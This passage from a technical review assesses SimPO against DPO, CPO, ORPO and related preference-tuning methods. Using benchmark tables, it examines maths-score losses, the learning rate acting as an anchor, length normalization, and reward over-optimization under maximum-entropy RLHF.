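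The tuning was careful, but SimPO had more settings to search. It had 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, while ORPO had four values of $\lambda$ and DPO and CPO had three values of $\beta$ each, all with the same four learning rates. CPO's likelihood weight stayed at 1, so the comparison doesn't show how CPO would do with a smaller weight. Every method also started from a fine-tuned model, a setting in which Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO does better without its likelihood term. CPO beat SimPO on one result, scoring 22.6 to 21.0 with the Mistral instruct model on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical prompts. Its AlpacaEval answers were 48% longer than SimPO's in that set-up, and Arena-Hard has no correction for length.

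SimPO's lead over DPO is not clear evidence against reference models. Adding length normalization to DPO raised its score on the Mistral base model from 15.1 to 21.0, nearly matching SimPO's. On the Mistral instruct model, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8 to 21.7, so length normalization can't explain SimPO's lead there.

### The cost in maths

Meng and colleagues also ran SimPO on six academic tests. Its average score stayed within 2 points of the starting model's, as did its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It did worse on GSM8K, a maths test, and the table shows accuracy on that test.

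| Training | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

SimPO lost between 5 and 18 points in every set-up. DPO lost about as much in two of them, so its reference model did not reliably prevent the loss. CPO and ORPO mostly kept their scores, and Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's result to its likelihood term. But RRHF also has a likelihood term, and its score fell to 4.8% on the Mistral base model.

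### Measured drift

SimPO has no penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, but Meng and colleagues plotted this divergence during training and called it "reasonably small". It grew as $\beta$ shrank, under both SimPO and DPO. On the Mistral base model, a smaller $\beta$ could still improve the AlpacaEval score. However, they measured the divergence on held-out preferred responses, so the measurement, like SLiC's KL term, covers only text from the dataset.

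Meng and colleagues also varied the margin $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ reduced the average log-likelihood of preferred responses and improved the policy's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs. The AlpacaEval score rose at first and then fell, and they report that too large a margin can eventually lead to degeneration. So SimPO can somewhat lower the likelihood of preferred responses without harming chat quality, as Razin and colleagues would expect of benign displacement. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, though they warn that a SimPO policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

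### A likelihood term or a lower learning rate

They tested a likelihood term on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using new pairs ranked by a stronger reward model. Adding cross-entropy on the preferred response cut the length-controlled score from 53.7 to 41.4 but raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering about two thirds of what SimPO had lost. They report one such run and don't give the term's weight. The weight matters because, with the $\beta$ of 10 used here, SimPO's gradient on each token's log-probability is at most 0.033 in magnitude for a 300-token response. The cross-entropy term as written is a sum over tokens, so even a weight of 0.1 would give a gradient about three times that maximum.

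Meng and colleagues trained their Llama-3 models again at lower learning rates after users reported that the released versions were worse at maths and general knowledge. The GSM8K and MMLU scores here differ from those above because the questions were given without worked examples.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
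| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Halving the learning rate lowered the chat score by 9 points and preserved nearly all of the maths score. Adding the likelihood term lowered the chat score by 12 points and left the maths score 4.6 points below its starting value. The two maths tests differ, and a better-chosen weight on the likelihood term might close the gap, but on these figures the lower learning rate was the better anchor. The learning rate made little difference for Gemma-2-9B-it, which scored between 71.0 and 72.4 on AlpacaEval at three learning rates, up from 51.1, and kept its GSM8K score at about 87 to 88.

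### Length normalization, a single pass and the model's own samples

Of the likely substitutes for an anchor, Meng and colleagues published results of separate tests for only the learning rate and length normalization. Without normalization, SimPO's score fell from 21.5 to 11.9 on the Mistral base model and from 32.1 to 19.1 on the instruct model, and the outputs contained long, repetitive patterns. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the scores less, to 16.8 and 30.9.

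*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much milder effect, with SimPO without length normalization scoring 30.5 on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 42.4 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The higher Mistral figure is easier to believe because the preferred and dispreferred responses in the original instruct data have similar lengths, so normalization should matter less. Removing normalization also multiplies the effective $\beta$ by response length, so a run that doesn't retune $\beta$ would test both changes at once.

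The evidence for a single pass is weaker. Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three passes in preliminary runs and found that one generally worked best for all methods, but they report no scores. With 64,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, one pass is about 500 steps. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that training SimPO to convergence is never feasible because it has no reference policy to guard against overfitting, which would make early stopping part of the method.

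Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of training on the model's own samples. The base and instruct set-ups differ in whether they use such samples, but they also start from different models. Self-generated pairs can't be essential, because SimPO improved the base models using pairs that other models had written. SimPO can still work when fresh samples are drawn between rounds. *SelfCite* (2025), which trains models to cite the passages that support their statements, ran SimPO for three rounds on 2,000 new examples each, and the model improved in every round.

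### Re-tests in 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods in a single codebase, training Qwen 2.5 chat models of four sizes for three passes over GSM8K problems. The table gives test accuracy.

| Model size | Start | Fine-tuning | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
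| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO came last of 20 preference losses and was the only one that differed significantly from DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO and DPO-Positive, which both support the preferred response's likelihood, came first and second.

These runs are a harsh test of SimPO because Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. With these settings, the weight on a pair falls to one half only when the preferred response leads by 5 nats per token, which is practically out of reach. The weight starts at 0.62 and is still 0.57 at a lead of 2 nats per token. The loss therefore does almost nothing to reduce the weight as the lead grows, like the unlikelihood baseline that degenerated in the DPO paper. Surprisingly, the same settings gave the best score at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes this to scale and finds that SimPO's answers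 at that size were unusually well formatted, which strict scoring rewards. Formatting matters a lot in the 3B scores too, where more lenient scoring raised the untrained model from 10.7% to 62.9%.

SimPO has done better on chat data. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters for three chat models on UltraFeedback. SimPO kept all three within 0.3 points of their starting MT-Bench scores. ORPO, despite its likelihood term, lowered the score from 6.33 to 2.12 on Llama-3.2-3B and from 7.35 to 5.41 on Qwen3-4B. These drops are far too large to be noise, but Sinha and colleagues do not identify the cause. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reuses the later Llama-3 preference data from the SimPO project and finds that SimPO scores slightly higher than DPO on Arena-Hard (30.0 versus 28.9).

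### From SimPO to maximum-entropy RLHF

All these results come from fixed datasets or a few rounds of resampling. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, asked what happens when the policy generates new responses throughout training. They derive SimPO's ranking loss from an objective that replaces RLHF's KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's probabilities:

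$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

As Liu, Liu and Cohan had also noted, this is DPO's derivation with a uniform reference. Çağatan and Akgün treat length normalization and $\gamma$ as practical additions. Length normalization actually fits the theory quite well. Dividing the entropy term by $|y|$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\alpha}{|y|} \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{|y|} + c(x)$$

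where $c(x)$ cancels within a pair and the middle term nearly does if both responses are long. The margin $\gamma$ has no such origin.

For the online experiments, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other samples for the same prompt. The reward came from a learned reward model, plus either the length-normalized entropy bonus or the usual KL penalty. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. In the table, "over-optimized" means training exploited the reward model and the summaries got worse.

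| Model size | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | over-optimized | stable at 10⁻⁷ | stable |
| 2.8B | over-optimized | over-optimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | stable |
| 6.9B | over-optimized | stable at 10⁻⁷ | stable |

The 2.8B model failed at all six entropy coefficients, from 0.01 to 0.5. The entropy bonus doesn't explain why other runs were stable, because the 1B model did about as well at the low learning rate with a coefficient of zero. That run had no anchor in its reward, so the low learning rate was again what kept the model close to its starting point, as an anchor would. The entropy bonus rose in over-optimized runs and declined in stable ones.

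This happens because the entropy bonus grows whenever the policy's responses become less probable, whatever they contain. Unlike a KL penalty, it does not pull a drifting policy back. A policy that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would receive the largest possible bonus, 10.8 times the coefficient. Tighter limits on the size of each update did not stabilize the 2.8B model. Reversing the sign, so that entropy reduced the reward, stabilized the 1B model at the higher learning rate but produced no stable improvement at 2.8B. Each setting was run only once, so the odd behavior of the middle size could be partly chance, and no direct replication seems to have appeared since.

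Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO succeeds offline because fixed data keep training close to text the model might have written, and because $\gamma$ replaces the margin that a reference model supplies in DPO. To support the second point, they show that the reference margin stayed within a narrow range during a DPO run. But they plot batch averages, which would look steady even if individual pairs varied widely, and some UltraFeedback pairs have reference margins near −100. SimPO also trains without collapse at $\gamma = 0$.

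Their own offline runs point to the learning rate instead. With Pythia-1B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO on this task, SimPO over-optimized at every $\gamma$, and larger margins made the over-optimization worse. SimPO worked well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. DPO's reference model seems to have widened the range of safe learning rates.

A KL penalty doesn't always work online either. In *ARMOR* (2026), the penalty failed to stop over-optimization once training ran long enough for it to emerge. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the policy could still collapse onto a few shortcuts, while a very heavy penalty suppressed good changes along with bad ones. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that several large reasoning projects with rule-based rewards have trained without any KL penalty, and calls the penalty a "last-resort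 hedge" against a flawed reward. Li's best result at 1.5 billion parameters fits this view. Online reinforcement learning with no KL penalty reached 58.0% on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers.
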